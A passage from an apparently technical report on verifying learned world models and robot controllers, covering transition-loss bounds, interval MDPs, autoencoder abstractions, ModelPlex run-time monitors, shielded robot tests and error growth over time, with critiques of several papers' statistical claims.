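A bound of 1 or more is uninformative. With a loss of 0.2, the bound is informative only if γ is below 0.83, and with a loss of 0.6, only if γ is below 0.63. At such values of γ, a collision ten steps ahead has little weight. The paper describes the measured losses themselves as upper bounds on the average difference in value, but for reachability the inequality above supports this only when γ is at most 0.5.

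### Where the loss comes from

The estimate can exceed the true loss, but only because of randomness in the environment. If the next latent state depends on a fair coin flip and the finite model predicts exactly that, the true loss is 0 and the estimate is 0.5. Delgrange and colleagues therefore expect the true loss to be lower than their measurements in many cases. In the standard versions of CartPole and MountainCar, however, the state and action determine the next state, so the estimate equals the true loss, apart from the random restarts between episodes.

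They attribute the remaining loss to the step from continuous states to discrete ones, and the robot by the wall shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the robot moves exactly by d′ = 0.8d + 0.4 and its distances are spread evenly over the cell [1.0, 1.5]. It stays in the cell if d is below 1.375 and moves to the next cell if d is larger. A finite model with the correct frequencies gives 75% to staying and 25% to leaving. The total variation distance between the model's prediction and the robot's actual move is therefore 0.25 when the robot stays and 0.75 when it leaves. The average is 0.375, even though the robot's movement is deterministic and the model's frequencies are correct.

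Smaller cells don't necessarily help. If the engineer halves all the cells, the average loss over the same distances rises to about 0.44, because total variation counts a landing in the neighbouring cell as a complete miss, however small the cells are.

A very coarse model can have a much lower loss. Suppose a robot collides on one step in 1,000, always from the same 1% of situations, where its chance of a collision is 10%. A finite model with two states, "safe" and "collided", and a collision probability of 0.001 per step has a loss of about 0.002. At γ = 0.99, the average gap is then at most 0.2. But the model gives every safe state the same risk, so it can't be used to find the dangerous situations. Such coarse models can arise in practice because autoencoders tend to collapse many states into one code. In one CartPole run without countermeasures, only two latent states remained in use.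 Delgrange and colleagues prevent this by adjusting the training objective over time and replaying steps from rarely used codes more often.

### What the bound assumes

The environment must be ergodic, which means that under any policy it keeps returning to all of its states, and the share of time it spends in each one over the long run doesn't depend on where it started. Training in episodes satisfies this because the environment restarts after each episode. Without ergodicity, the guarantee covers only sets of states that the robot enters and never leaves. If the robot crashes and stays where it is, the guarantee may cover only the crashed state.

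The encoder must also give states with different labels different codes, which Delgrange and colleagues ensure by reserving some bits of the code for the labels. Premise 4 then holds between the finite model and the environment's recorded labels, provided a program can compute those labels from the environment's state. This guarantee doesn't help if the label "unsafe" depends on the range sensor rather than on the bumper in front of the sensor.

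Finally, the recorded steps must come from the stationary distribution of the distilled policy. A new policy visits states with different frequencies, so L must be measured again, just as a conformal bound must be recalibrated.

Averaging over the stationary distribution also makes the guarantee weak for rarely visited states. To bound the gap in a single state, the engineer divides the average bound by the share of time the robot spends there. If the average gap is at most 0.01, a state where the robot spends 10% of its time has a gap of at most 0.1. For a state where it spends 0.1% of its time, the bound is 10, which rules nothing out. Two states with the same code can differ in value by at most the sum of their bounds.

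Safety claims usually concern rare states. A good policy seldom brings the robot close to the wall, so the finite model may be badly wrong there and still have a small average loss. Even the starting state is rare, since a robot that restarts every 200 steps spends only 0.5% of its time there. The bound for a run from the start is therefore 200 times the average bound. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 for a run from the start requires a transition loss of about 2.5 in a million.

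### Smaller models for separate rooms

In *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) train the latent policy and finite model together, so there is no original policy to distil. They also divide the environment into rooms connected by a known map. In each room, the agent learns a separate policy for leaving by each exit without hitting a moving obstacle. A planning algorithm then uses the finite models of the rooms to choose which exit to take in each room.

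An engineer can reuse a room's policies and guarantees in similar rooms, or when the overall task changes. In a case study of an agent that must reach a distant place, a standard reinforcement learning method struggled, while the combined controller succeeded with high probability. The finite models predicted success rates close to those observed.

Short tasks suit this kind of bound because an engineer can use a lower discount factor without ignoring most of the run. But the method relies on simulators of the rooms, so its guarantees relate the finite models to the simulators. For each entrance, the model of a room also includes a distribution of starting situations, such as where the obstacles are when the agent arrives. If the obstacles in the real building are elsewhere, the stationary distribution changes and the measured loss no longer applies.

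### An interval model of a camera and its network

A transition loss reduces all errors to one average. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, instead measure a separate interval for each part of the state space. They study systems in which a neural network estimates the state from a camera image and a controller acts on the estimate. The controller and the equations of motion are known, and only the error of the estimate is uncertain. The method has three steps:

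1. Divide the states into tiles and the possible estimates into bins. In each tile, count how often the estimate falls into each bin, and compute a confidence interval for each frequency.
2. For each tile and bin, use the controller and the equations of motion to find the tiles that the system can reach in one step.
3. Combine the results into an interval MDP, and have a model checker compute the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow.

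The counts cover everything between the true state and the estimate, including the camera, the lighting and the network, so no one has to analyse the network's weights or model the images.

The result is a nested guarantee. If the model checker finds a success probability of at least 1 − β, and the intervals all hold with confidence 1 − α, then

Pr over the data [ Pr over runs (success) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

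Here β is an upper bound on the probability that a run fails, and α is the chance that the intervals estimated from the data don't contain the true frequencies. If they do contain them, the worst case over the intervals is a valid bound, as with any sound interval MDP.

Both experiments use simulated systems. In the first, an agent starts at the corner (0, 0) of a 12-by-12 square and must come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in at most 100 steps, without hitting either of two barriers. This experiment uses no camera. The agent knows its own position but receives a noisy estimate of the waypoint's. Peper and colleagues divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each, 115,200 in total.

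With α = 0.05, the model checker proved a success probability of at least 0.6909 from the origin. In four separate tests under the original conditions, the observed success rate was 1.000. The bound is therefore very conservative, partly because the finite model allows about five times as many transitions as the real system makes.

Direct testing gives a much tighter result for this one start. The runs in each test put the success rate above 0.9947 at 99% confidence, without a model. The finite model is useful because it also covers other starts. The paper lists bounds for ten of them, ranging from 0.6909 to 0.8430, all from the same data.

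Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. For tiles of the same size, it gives a lower bound of 0.5837 in one place and 0.9998 in another, without explaining the difference. It also gives the noise in the training data a constant variance of 0.5 in one passage and a variance of up to 4.0 in another.

The second experiment is a version of MountainCar in which a network estimates the car's position from noisy images. It uses 1,008 tiles with 100 estimates in each. The method proved a success probability of 0.9991 from two starting states, but in both the car is already high on the hill, moving fast, and only a few steps from the goal. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that systems with nonlinear motion are hard for their method, because the finite model easily becomes either too conservative or too large.

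### Checking the model in a new environment

The guarantee applies to the environment that produced the data. To test whether the intervals hold in another environment, Peper and colleagues collect new runs there. In each tile, they start with a uniform Bayesian prior over the frequencies of the estimates and update it with the new counts. The tile's validity score is the share of random draws from the updated distribution in which all the frequencies lie within the old intervals. The model's score is the median over the tiles.

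In four tests of the waypoint task under the original conditions, the model's score was between 0.65 and 0.78. Ten other tests shifted the estimates by 2.45 units or more, and the score was 0 in all of them. The observed success rate in these tests fell from 50.5% at the smallest shift to 2.5% at a shift of 3. Any threshold between 0 and 0.65 would have separated the two groups of tests.

These were easy cases, though, because an environment counted as shifted only if its success rate was clearly outside the range the model checker had computed, 0.5837 to 1. Peper and colleagues left out all shifts between 0 and 2.45 because they couldn't classify them with confidence. A shift that lowered the success rate from 1 to 0.7 would still leave it within that range, but the experiment doesn't show how the score would change.

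### Gaps between the algorithms and the theorems

The guarantee requires every interval in the model to be correct, and the algorithm doesn't ensure this. Within each tile, it divides α by the number of bins, so the tile's intervals are all correct with 95% confidence, but it makes no such correction across tiles. If each of the 576 tiles independently had a 5% chance of containing a wrong interval, about 29 tiles would contain one on average, and the chance that none did would be less than one in a trillion. The true chance of an error is probably lower because the intervals are conservative, but the method doesn't prove the stated 95% confidence for the whole model.

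Dividing α by the number of tiles as well would correct this. In the MountainCar experiment, which has 11 bins per tile, the interval for an estimate that appears in 50 of 100 samples extends about 0.14 to either side. With the correction, it would extend more than 0.2, so the verified probabilities would be lower.

Another problem is that the algorithm computes no interval for estimates that never appeared in the data, which amounts to treating them as impossible. Yet with 100 samples and 11 bins, such an estimate could still have a probability of up to 5.9% by the method's own formula. If a camera network occasionally makes a gross error, that error could therefore be missing from the data, and model checking would leave it out. Giving each unseen estimate an interval from zero to that upper limit would include the error.

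The intervals also describe the estimates at the sampled positions, but the finite model is sound only if the intervals hold at every position within a tile. In the waypoint task, the noise depends on the distance to the waypoint, so the frequencies vary across a tile.

To find the tiles reachable in one step, the algorithm evaluates the equations of motion only at the corners of each tile and bin. This can miss states reached from the middle, as in the earlier example of the V-shaped function. The MountainCar controller is a neural network that chooses between pushing left, pushing right and doing nothing, so it might choose one action at all the corners and another inside. Peper and colleagues report that the finite model covered 100% of the real system's recorded runs. This is good evidence that few transitions are missing, but it doesn't prove that none are, so the transitions are empirically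 faithful but not sound.

The median score doesn't support the theorem about new environments. This theorem has the same form as the first but replaces 1 − α with the probability that the new environment lies within the intervals, which again means every interval in every tile. The updated beliefs about different tiles are independent, so this probability is the product of the tiles' scores. Even if the new runs had visited only 100 tiles, at least 50 of them would have scores no higher than the median of 0.78, so the product would be at most about 4 in a million.

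Peper and colleagues chose the median because a few tiles with little data can make the lowest score very small. They describe the theorem as a guarantee for their most conservative method, which uses the lowest score. But the lowest score is also too high, since a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor. The median is still useful for detecting large shifts, and the experiment supports that use.

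The theorem also presents the score as a probability over possible sets of validation data. But a Bayesian score is a degree of belief given one particular set, and it depends on the engineer's prior. In tiles with few observations, the uniform prior can affect the result as much as the data do.

### A worst-case abstraction of a compressed state

*Scalable Formal Verification via Autoencoder Latent Space Abstraction* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) also compares a latent finite model with the system itself, but its guarantee covers every state in a domain, including rare ones. The system may have many variables, such as laser scanner readings, and an unknown rule for determining the next state. An encoder compresses the state to a few numbers, and the finite model consists of cells in this smaller space. The paper applies the method to a 26-dimensional system controlled by a neural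 network, where a grid over the original state space with ten cells per dimension would need 10²⁶ cells.

When an encoder compresses the state, a single encoded value can have many possible successors even if the original system is deterministic. In their example with two variables, the next values are x′ = x + y and y′ = 0.1x − y, and the encoder keeps only the sum z = x + y. The next sum is then 1.1x. The states (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have z = 2, but the next sum is 2.2 from the first and 0 from the second.

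Reed and colleagues therefore predict a set of successors for each compressed state. They use a Gaussian process, the statistical method that Rausch and Oehlerking applied to conformance tests, with an additional hidden input that they vary over its range to produce the set. They widen the set by a bound on the prediction error and draw an arrow to every cell that it touches. If all paths from a cell satisfy the property, the real system also satisfies it from every state that the encoder maps to that cell.

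The theorem's confidence level concerns only the labels. The method finds where an unsafe region lies in the compressed space by sampling points from the region, passing them through the encoder and adding a safety distance around the results. There is a small probability that the sample misses part of the region. An engineer can reduce this probability by sampling more points, which requires no new measurements of the system.

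No confidence level covers the arrows, which depend on an assumption. The error bound for the Gaussian process holds only if the unknown function belongs to a certain class of smooth functions and its complexity, measured by a number B, doesn't exceed a known limit. Reed and colleagues point out that an engineer can calculate B from a Lipschitz constant of the system. But for an unknown system, the engineer has to assume that constant instead. If the assumed constant is too low, the finite model may lack arrows for transitions the system makes, even when the reported confidence for the labels is 99%.

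Nobody observes the hidden input's values, so the method fits one to each data point during training. For the error bound to apply, the engineer must also assume that a sufficiently smooth function passes through the data with these fitted values.

The theorem also assumes that the system is deterministic and that the engineer can observe its full state. A robot whose wheels sometimes slip on a wet floor meets neither condition unless the state includes whatever determines when they slip.

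## Conditions outside every error bound, and checking them during operation

Prediction error does not reflect hazards that no predicted variable describes, or situations that nobody measured. Premises 4 and 5 therefore need separate support. The glass door, the worn robot and the fast approach below are invented examples in which the proof is correct but the robot still does harm.

### Labels that miss the hazard

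A delivery robot detects obstacles with LiDAR, a scanner that times the reflections of laser pulses. The label "collision" applies to any state with a reading below 0.2 metres, and an engineer has proved that the robot never reaches such a state. At a glass door, most of the light passes through the pane or bounces off to the side, so the scanner detects no reflection and the software records the scanner's maximum range. The robot drives into the door, even though the world model predicted every reading correctly and no reading fell below 0.2 metres.

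*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes a real robot whose software averages neighbouring laser beams to suppress isolated dropouts. If none of the neighbours has a valid reading, the software assigns the beam 3.0 metres, the largest value in its range. A glass pane could cause this by blanking out all the neighbours at once. Assigning zero instead would be safer, but the robot would stop at every dropout.

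Other hazards don't depend on distance. Corsi and colleagues exclude requirements that a robot can infer only from rich observations, such as not placing a glass cup near the edge of a table. A robot that places the cup there satisfies every collision rule. A more accurate network wouldn't help in either case. Someone has to list the harms that matter and check that the label responds to each, for example by putting a sheet of glass in front of the scanner.

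### Variables the model leaves out

Suppose the robot near the wall wears down with use, so that n weeks after its measurement it moves by

d′ = 0.8d + 0.4 − 0.01n.

When the robot was new, the engineer correctly found a one-step error of at most 0.05 metres. The error exceeds that bound after week 5. In week n the robot settles 2 − 0.05n metres from the wall, so after week 20 it settles less than a metre away. The proof has no variable for wear, so it can't be used to work out when the guarantee stops holding.

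A missing variable affects the measured error only if it varied during the tests. If the tests included both dry and wet floors, the network couldn't fit both, and the error bound would correctly be large. If every floor was dry, the bound would be small. A small error can therefore mean either that the network is good or that the missing variable didn't change during the tests.

People and vehicles cause the same problem, and they can appear within a single time step. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, and the planner chooses it. A delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop. They conclude that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish a world model's safety. An interval MDP doesn't solve this, because its intervals can't add an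 event that the model omits.

### Outside the sampled domain

The engineer measured the robot's error between 1 and 3 metres from the wall. An operator then starts it at 6 metres. The robot covers 0.2d − 0.4 metres per step, so it sets off at 0.8 metres per step, four times as fast as in any test. The network predicts that it will slow down smoothly, but at this speed the wheels lock and the robot slides into the wall.

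Here it is easy to detect when the robot is outside the domain, because the domain is a range of one measured variable and a program can prevent the robot from starting beyond 3 metres. With many variables, checking the range of each one separately is a weak test, since a new combination can be made up entirely of values that are each within their usual range.

Software can also hide when a system has left the conditions its error bounds cover. On their physical robot, Corsi and colleagues clip LiDAR readings to between 0 and 3 metres, and clip the tracked position to the bounds of the arena. Clipping a reading of 8 metres to 3 is harmless for avoiding nearby obstacles, but a robot outside the arena would appear to be at its edge. A range check on the clipped position would always pass, so the check has to use the raw values.

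Optimisation makes exits more likely, as the high-reward shortcut in the warehouse described by Delgrange illustrates.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

These gaps are central to a wider dispute. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Its approach combines a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. One proposed use is a DNA synthesis machine that makes a sequence only when there is a proof that the risk of harm stays below a set bound.

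Critics mostly accept that such proofs are possible but doubt the model and the specification. For example, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of how it acts in a human body and detailed data about that body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and calls it "wildly past the state of the art". He favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Critics also point out that a valid proof about a machine doesn't show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

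Supporters reply that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones whose safety is provable. They add that physics and engineering already provide precise models of many materials and machines. They also argue that testing is a poor defence against an intelligent adversary, who will look for the cases the tests missed. That is a good argument against relying on tests, but the adversary can also look for whatever the world model leaves out.

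Max Tegmark takes the other side in *Provably Safe AI*. He describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated procedure turned it into Python code, and a verification tool proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, and he compares this requirement to the rules for selling drugs.

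The two examples support different conclusions. Addition has no environment, so a proof about the code needs no second link. The bounds on a drug's side effects come from clinical trials, so they are statistical and apply to the kinds of patients who took part. A law requiring bounds of that kind would be much weaker than one requiring proof.

Much of the dispute arises because each side has different systems in mind. Proofs can establish a lot about software and cryptography, where the surroundings are also largely formal. For a robot in a known building, proofs can be useful, but they hold only under certain assumptions. For the effects of a new virus, there is no adequate model on which to base a proof.

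Most 2026 papers on world models present their guarantees as conditional, as Akinwande and colleagues do for their synthetic camera. Delgrange proposes treating verification as continuous calibration between the world model and the environment. When the safety margin becomes too small, the verifier would reject risky policy updates, request more data or refine the model. The guarantee would then be an estimate that changes during operation.

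### Code world models

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* makes a more ambitious claim about replacing the learned network with a program written by a language model. According to the paper, this moves the gap between model and environment, and any remaining error "lives entirely in the specification and in perception". Several of the paper's authors work at Quome, which hosts the software framework it uses.

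The experiments support the claim where a correct program exists. On three test environments, the generated programs were exact in all 24 rollouts of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each next state directly made at least one error in every rollout. But the environments were short, deterministic programs with hand-written rules, simulating things like a queue of patients or a backlog of software tasks, so an exact program already existed for each one.

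"Entirely" is accurate only if the program is right, and the paper's verification doesn't establish this, so the transitions can also contain errors. The framework accepts a program if it has the required form and keeps the declared invariants on a set of test inputs. A second language model may also review it. When a small language model wrote the programs, the framework accepted every one, yet none reproduced all branches of the true rules.

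Checking invariants is not enough, as the robot example shows. An engineer might declare that the robot's distance to the wall is never negative. Both d′ = 0.8d + 0.4 and the wet-floor rule d′ = 0.8d + 0.1 satisfy this, so the check would accept either program for either floor. The paper acknowledges that "verified" doesn't mean equal to the true dynamics, and that a world with subtly wrong rules is "a confidently-wrong teacher".

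A code world model is a program that people can read, so an engineer can notice that it has no variable for the state of the floor. That omission would be very hard to find in a network's weights. The glass door remains a problem, because a correct rule for stopping at obstacles doesn't help if perception reports a clear path. The paper treats the step from raw observations to symbolic states as a separate concern.

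### A monitor derived from a proof

Nobody can list every way the world might depart from a model, but a program can check during operation whether it has departed. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such a program, called a monitor, from a verified model. The model describes a controller and the physical system around it, and a proof shows that every run of the model is safe.

Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. An obvious monitor would raise an alarm when the water passes the maximum level m, but by then the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex instead compares consecutive measurements and asks whether any run of the model leads from the previous state to the current one. A theorem prover reduces this question to arithmetic in advance. It proves whatever holds for every run, and the conditions it can't prove in general become the monitor:

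- The flow f satisfies −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, where x is the previous level and ε is the longest time between control decisions.
- The new level is x + f · t, where t is the time that has passed.
- t is between 0 and ε, and neither level is negative.

The first condition is about the controller, and the second is about the physics. A leak would violate the second condition, so the monitor would raise an alarm even though a leaking tank is in no danger of overflowing. The generated monitor uses interval arithmetic, so rounding can cause a false alarm but can't make the monitor miss a violation.

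Mitsch and Platzer prove that the current state is safe if the first state meets the starting condition of the model's safety proof and every pair of consecutive states so far has passed the monitor. Each passing pair is a piece of a run of the model, and the pieces join into one run, which the safety proof covers.

The theorem needs no bound on the model's error because the monitor tests each transition after it happens. For the same reason, the theorem covers only the states measured so far, not the next state or the moments between measurements. Variables outside the model that don't affect it or its safety condition, such as the water's temperature, can change freely. But the engineer can't use the theorem to check whether the safety condition leaves out something harmful.

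The same idea works for a finite abstraction, without a theorem prover. A program records the robot's cell at each step and checks that the table has an arrow from the previous cell to the current one. As long as every check passes, the robot's run is a path of the abstraction. If the labels are right, the run so far has every safety property that the model checker proved for all paths. The argument doesn't involve the network, so for this run it doesn't depend on either link.

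On the wet floor, a robot that starts at 1.5 metres is at 1.3 metres after one step. The table has no transition from [1.5, 2.0] to [1.0, 1.5], so the alarm goes off three steps before the robot gets within a metre of the wall.

Probabilities are harder to monitor because a single transition contradicts a Markov decision process only if the model gives it probability zero. The engineer needs many transitions to detect a wrong probability, as in the offline comparison of an interval model with a new environment.

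### What the fallback must guarantee

When a monitor's check fails, a fallback takes control, for example by closing the tank's inlet or stopping the robot. An alarm based on the last transition may come too late, because that transition may already have caused the harm. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor. Before each control decision takes effect, it tests whether the system could reach an unsafe state by the next check if reality departs from the model by up to a stated amount. If so, the fallback takes over at once.

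Suppose the engineer assumes that the robot's next distance is never more than 0.3 metres below the prediction, and knows that the fallback needs 0.2 metres to stop it. The next distance must then be at least 1.2 metres in the worst case, which requires

0.8d + 0.4 − 0.3 ≥ 1.2, or d ≥ 1.375.

On the wet floor, the robot moves from 1.5 to 1.3 metres. The fallback takes over there and stops it at 1.1 metres.

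The stopping distance has to be correct for the wet floor. The fallback may run just when the original model has failed, so a proof that it is safe in that model is not enough. Mitsch and Platzer state that no safety guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. In that case, the monitor can still detect departures when it samples, but the fallback can only limit the damage.

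Run-time checking thus weakens the assumption about the second link. The robot's original proof required an error below 0.05 metres, whereas the fallback requires only a departure below 0.3 metres. A safe fallback must also exist in every state where the monitor might trigger it. Stopping usually works for a slow indoor robot, but an aircraft in flight needs a different fallback.

### Sensor error

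The theorem is about the system's actual states, but a monitor receives only measurements. A real sensor would almost never show exactly x + f · t, so a monitor built from an exact model would trigger the fallback constantly. *ModelPlex* therefore includes the expected sensor error and disturbance in the model before proving it safe. The resulting monitor triggers the fallback only when the deviation is larger than expected.

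This tolerance weakens the check. If each of the robot's distance readings can be wrong by 0.02 metres, the errors in two consecutive readings can shift the comparison by 0.02 + 0.8 · 0.02 = 0.036 metres. To avoid false alarms, the monitor has to allow a difference of 0.05 + 0.036 = 0.086 metres between reading and prediction. The robot's true departure from the model can then reach 0.086 + 0.036 = 0.122 metres without triggering an alarm. A robot that starts at the previously guaranteed distance of 1.5 metres could therefore settle at 1.39 metres, which becomes the new guaranteed distance.

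The monitor can miss larger sensor faults entirely. If the range sensor freezes at 2.0 metres, the model predicts 0.8 · 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.0 for the next reading, so the monitor passes at every step, wherever the robot is. A glass door can have the same effect if the missing readings it causes match what the model predicts for open space. To catch such faults, the engineer needs a second source of information, such as wheel sensors or a bumper switch.

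### Confidence in several assumptions

A proof usually depends on several assumptions, and monitors often output a probability that each one holds. Suppose three monitors output 98% for a dry floor, 97% for the absence of people and 95% for a working sensor. If the assumptions fail independently, all three hold with probability 0.98 · 0.97 · 0.95, about 90.3%. Without assuming independence, the probability is at least 1 − (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05) = 90% and at most 95%.

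The lower limit is safe to use when the proof needs every assumption, and here it is only slightly below the probability under independence. The gap widens with more monitors. If ten assumptions each hold with probability 95%, the probability that all of them hold is about 60% if they are independent, but the guaranteed minimum is 50%.

Independence matters more when the proof needs only one of two assumptions to hold, such as a working main sensor or a working backup. If each sensor has a 95% chance of working and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 99.75%. If they always fail together, that chance is still 95%. A second LiDAR, for example, would probably miss the same glass door as the first.

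These calculations also assume that each monitor is calibrated, meaning that an assumption reported at 95% holds in 95% of such cases. An engineer can check calibration only in conditions that occur in the test data. The calculations leave out any assumption that has no monitor, which in effect gives it a probability of 100%.

### Eighteen runs with a physical robot

Corsi and colleagues tested a form of run-time checking on a wheeled robot, the Hello Robot Stretch 2. Their system, FEARL, contains no world model. A large network interprets the instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network, which also receives 11 LiDAR readings and chooses whether to turn left, turn right or drive forward. The engineers verify only the small network. The property they check has to hold for every list the large network could send, so it still holds if the large network misinterprets an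 instruction.

Five rules define safety. Each forbids certain actions when particular readings are below 0.2 metres, such as driving forward with an obstacle straight ahead. For the version used on the physical robot, the verifier certified 77.1% of the small network's possible inputs. For the remaining inputs, a program called a shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if a rule forbids it.

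In 18 episodes with the shield, the robot never collided and reached its goal 61.1% of the time. Without the shield, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of episodes. In simulation, two related versions without a shield had collided in only 1.3% and 2.7% of episodes, so simulated results can be a poor guide to a policy's behaviour on hardware.

Corsi and colleagues describe the safety mechanism on the real robot as "fully effective", but by the zero-failures bound, 18 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate as high as about 15% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 collision-free runs. They themselves argue that the most safety-critical systems would need infeasible amounts of testing.

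The comparison suggests that the shield helps. The paper doesn't state how many runs had no shield, but 27.8% matches 5 out of 18. If there were 18 runs in each group and the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall in the unshielded group only about 2.3% of the time. In one failure, the position tracker reported the wrong location but the robot still avoided obstacles, which fits the design because the rules use only the LiDAR.

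The verification is also probabilistic rather than sound in this report's terms, despite the word "certified". With a stated confidence of 97.6%, at most 0.5% of the certified inputs break a rule, and the shield doesn't act on those inputs. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 100 sample points used for this version, because 100 points without a violation rule out only violation rates above about 3.7% at that confidence. The bound on violations in operation also grows if the robot spends its time in a small part of the input space, as with automata learned from random words.

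Even a shield that always enforces the rules would leave some collisions possible. The 11 readings are 18 degrees apart, so at 0.2 metres the gaps between them are about 6 centimetres, wide enough for a chair leg. The software also averages each reading over three to five scans, at about ten scans per second. If somebody steps into a clear path 0.15 metres in front of the robot, a five-scan average stays above 0.2 metres until the fifth scan, almost half a second later. If the three leftmost and three rightmost readings are all below 0.2 metres, the rules forbid all three of the robot's actions, and it has no action for stopping.

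Corsi and colleagues write that the shield preserves the safety guarantees as long as the safety sensors are properly calibrated, but calibration would not remove the gaps between the readings or the delay from averaging. The 18 runs took place in a single indoor space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres, so even the 15% limit applies only to similar conditions.

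## How errors add up along the chain

Each step adds new error, and the error from earlier steps can grow or shrink as the system moves, so the one-step error alone isn't enough to work out how far the robot can drift from the network's predictions over a whole run. The calculations below assume that the labels are right and that the robot stays in the domain where the error bounds hold.

### The worst case over many steps

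From every state in the domain, the network's predicted next state is within e of the environment's actual next state. The network also has a Lipschitz constant L, so its predictions from two states a distance h apart are at most L · h apart.

The robot and the network start in the same state. After T steps the robot is at x_T, the network predicts y_T, and D_T is the distance between them. One step later,

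D_{T+1} = |g(x_T) − f(y_T)| ≤ |g(x_T) − f(x_T)| + |f(x_T) − f(y_T)| ≤ e + L · D_T.

Here e is the new error, and L · D_T limits what the network makes of the old deviation. Since D_0 = 0, repeating the step gives

D_T ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

For the robot near the wall, e = 0.05 and L = 0.8. The sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so the robot never deviates from the prediction by more than 0.25 metres, half of its 0.5-metre margin. If L were 1, the bound would grow by 0.05 metres per step and reach the full margin after 10 steps. If L were 1.1, the bound would be 0.47 metres after 7 steps and 0.57 metres after 8, so the proof would cover only 7 steps.

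The bound of 0.25 metres is the best possible for this network, because a robot that moves by d′ = 0.8d + 0.35 falls 0.05 metres short of the network's one-step prediction at every step and settles at 1.75 metres, while the network's own predictions settle at 2 metres.

Errors on the two links add up within each step. Suppose the table describes the exact formula, but the running network stores its weights in bfloat16, as in the earlier example. Between 1 and 3 metres, this rounding changes a prediction by at most 0.0027 metres. If the engineer found that the robot differs from the running network by at most 0.05 metres per step, then it differs from the exact formula by at most 0.0527 metres per step and 0.264 metres over any horizon.

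*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves the same rule for environments with a certain kind of randomness. Here L is the smaller of the network's and the environment's Lipschitz constants, so an engineer can compute an upper limit on L from the network's weights without knowing the environment's constant. However, the bound on the one-step error must hold for every state and action.

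Their rule assumes a fixed sequence of actions. A robot that reacts to its position may choose a different action once it has drifted, which changes how the deviation grows. For a policy with Lipschitz constant L_π, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) replaces the network's constant L_f with L_f(1 + L_π).

The general formula for L can be very pessimistic, because feedback often corrects a deviation. Suppose the network predicts d′ = d + a, where a is the distance the robot moves, and the policy chooses a = 0.4 − 0.2d. The formula gives L = 1 · (1 + 0.2) = 1.2, and the proof covers 6 steps. But substituting the policy into the prediction gives d′ = 0.8d + 0.4, so L is 0.8. This is the equation for the original robot, whose proof covers every horizon. Computing L for the network and policy together is therefore better.

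### Expanding, neutral and contracting directions

How much a more accurate network helps depends on L. The table shows how many steps the 0.5-metre margin covers:

| One-step error | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | every horizon | 10 steps | 7 steps |
| 0.005 | every horizon | 100 steps | 25 steps |
| 0.0005 | every horizon | 1,000 steps | 48 steps |

Cutting the network's error to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long when L is 1, but when L is 1.1, each such cut eventually adds only about 24 steps.

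Real systems usually have several directions that behave differently. A robot's distance from the wall may correct itself while its position along the wall drifts. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) derives a separate growth law for each direction. In an expanding direction, the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. In a neutral direction, errors add up linearly. In a contracting direction, they settle at a limit that is usually above zero.

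These are the three columns of the table, but Wang's main theorem applies them to a different quantity. The theorem covers networks designed to respect a symmetry, for example by predicting a rotated outcome for a rotated scene, and limits how much the prediction error can differ between a scene and its rotated copy. If a network is equally wrong about both scenes, that difference is zero however large the error is, so this theorem alone can't support premise 3.

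Another of Wang's results uses the network's actual one-step error and gives a logarithmic horizon for uniformly hyperbolic systems. Roughly, these are systems in which every direction steadily expands or contracts. Wang points out that even the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, don't meet this condition.

Wang also computes a guaranteed horizon from the network alone, using its Jacobian, which measures how strongly each prediction responds to a small change in state. This calculation tracks a single small deviation from the start and assumes no further errors. With a starting deviation of 0.05, a limit of 0.5 and a growth factor of 1.1, it gives 24 steps. If the environment adds a new error of 0.05 at every step, the worst-case rule gives only 7. The Jacobian calculation also uses a linear approximation of the network, so it is accurate only for small deviations.

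The growth rates in a network can also differ from those of the environment. On a simulated system with 40 variables, an ordinary network overestimated the fastest growth rate by a factor of about 3.4, while a network with the system's symmetry built in closely matched the true rates. An overestimate makes the claimed horizon safe but shorter than necessary, while an underestimate would make it too long.

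Some quantities are easier to predict than the full state. If the environment conserves a quantity exactly and the network changes it by at most η per step, then the error in that quantity after T steps is at most T · η, even if the system is chaotic. Suppose a network predicts the flow between two sealed tanks and creates or loses at most 0.01 litres per step. After 100 steps, its predicted total is wrong by at most 1 litre. This bound helps with properties of the total amount of water, but not with properties of the level in either tank.

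### Putting the error into the abstraction

If the engineer includes the error in the abstraction before checking it, they don't need to calculate the deviation separately. In the robot's widened table, distances in [1.5, 2.5] lead only to distances in [1.55, 2.45], so a robot that starts in the first range never comes within 1.5 metres of the wall.

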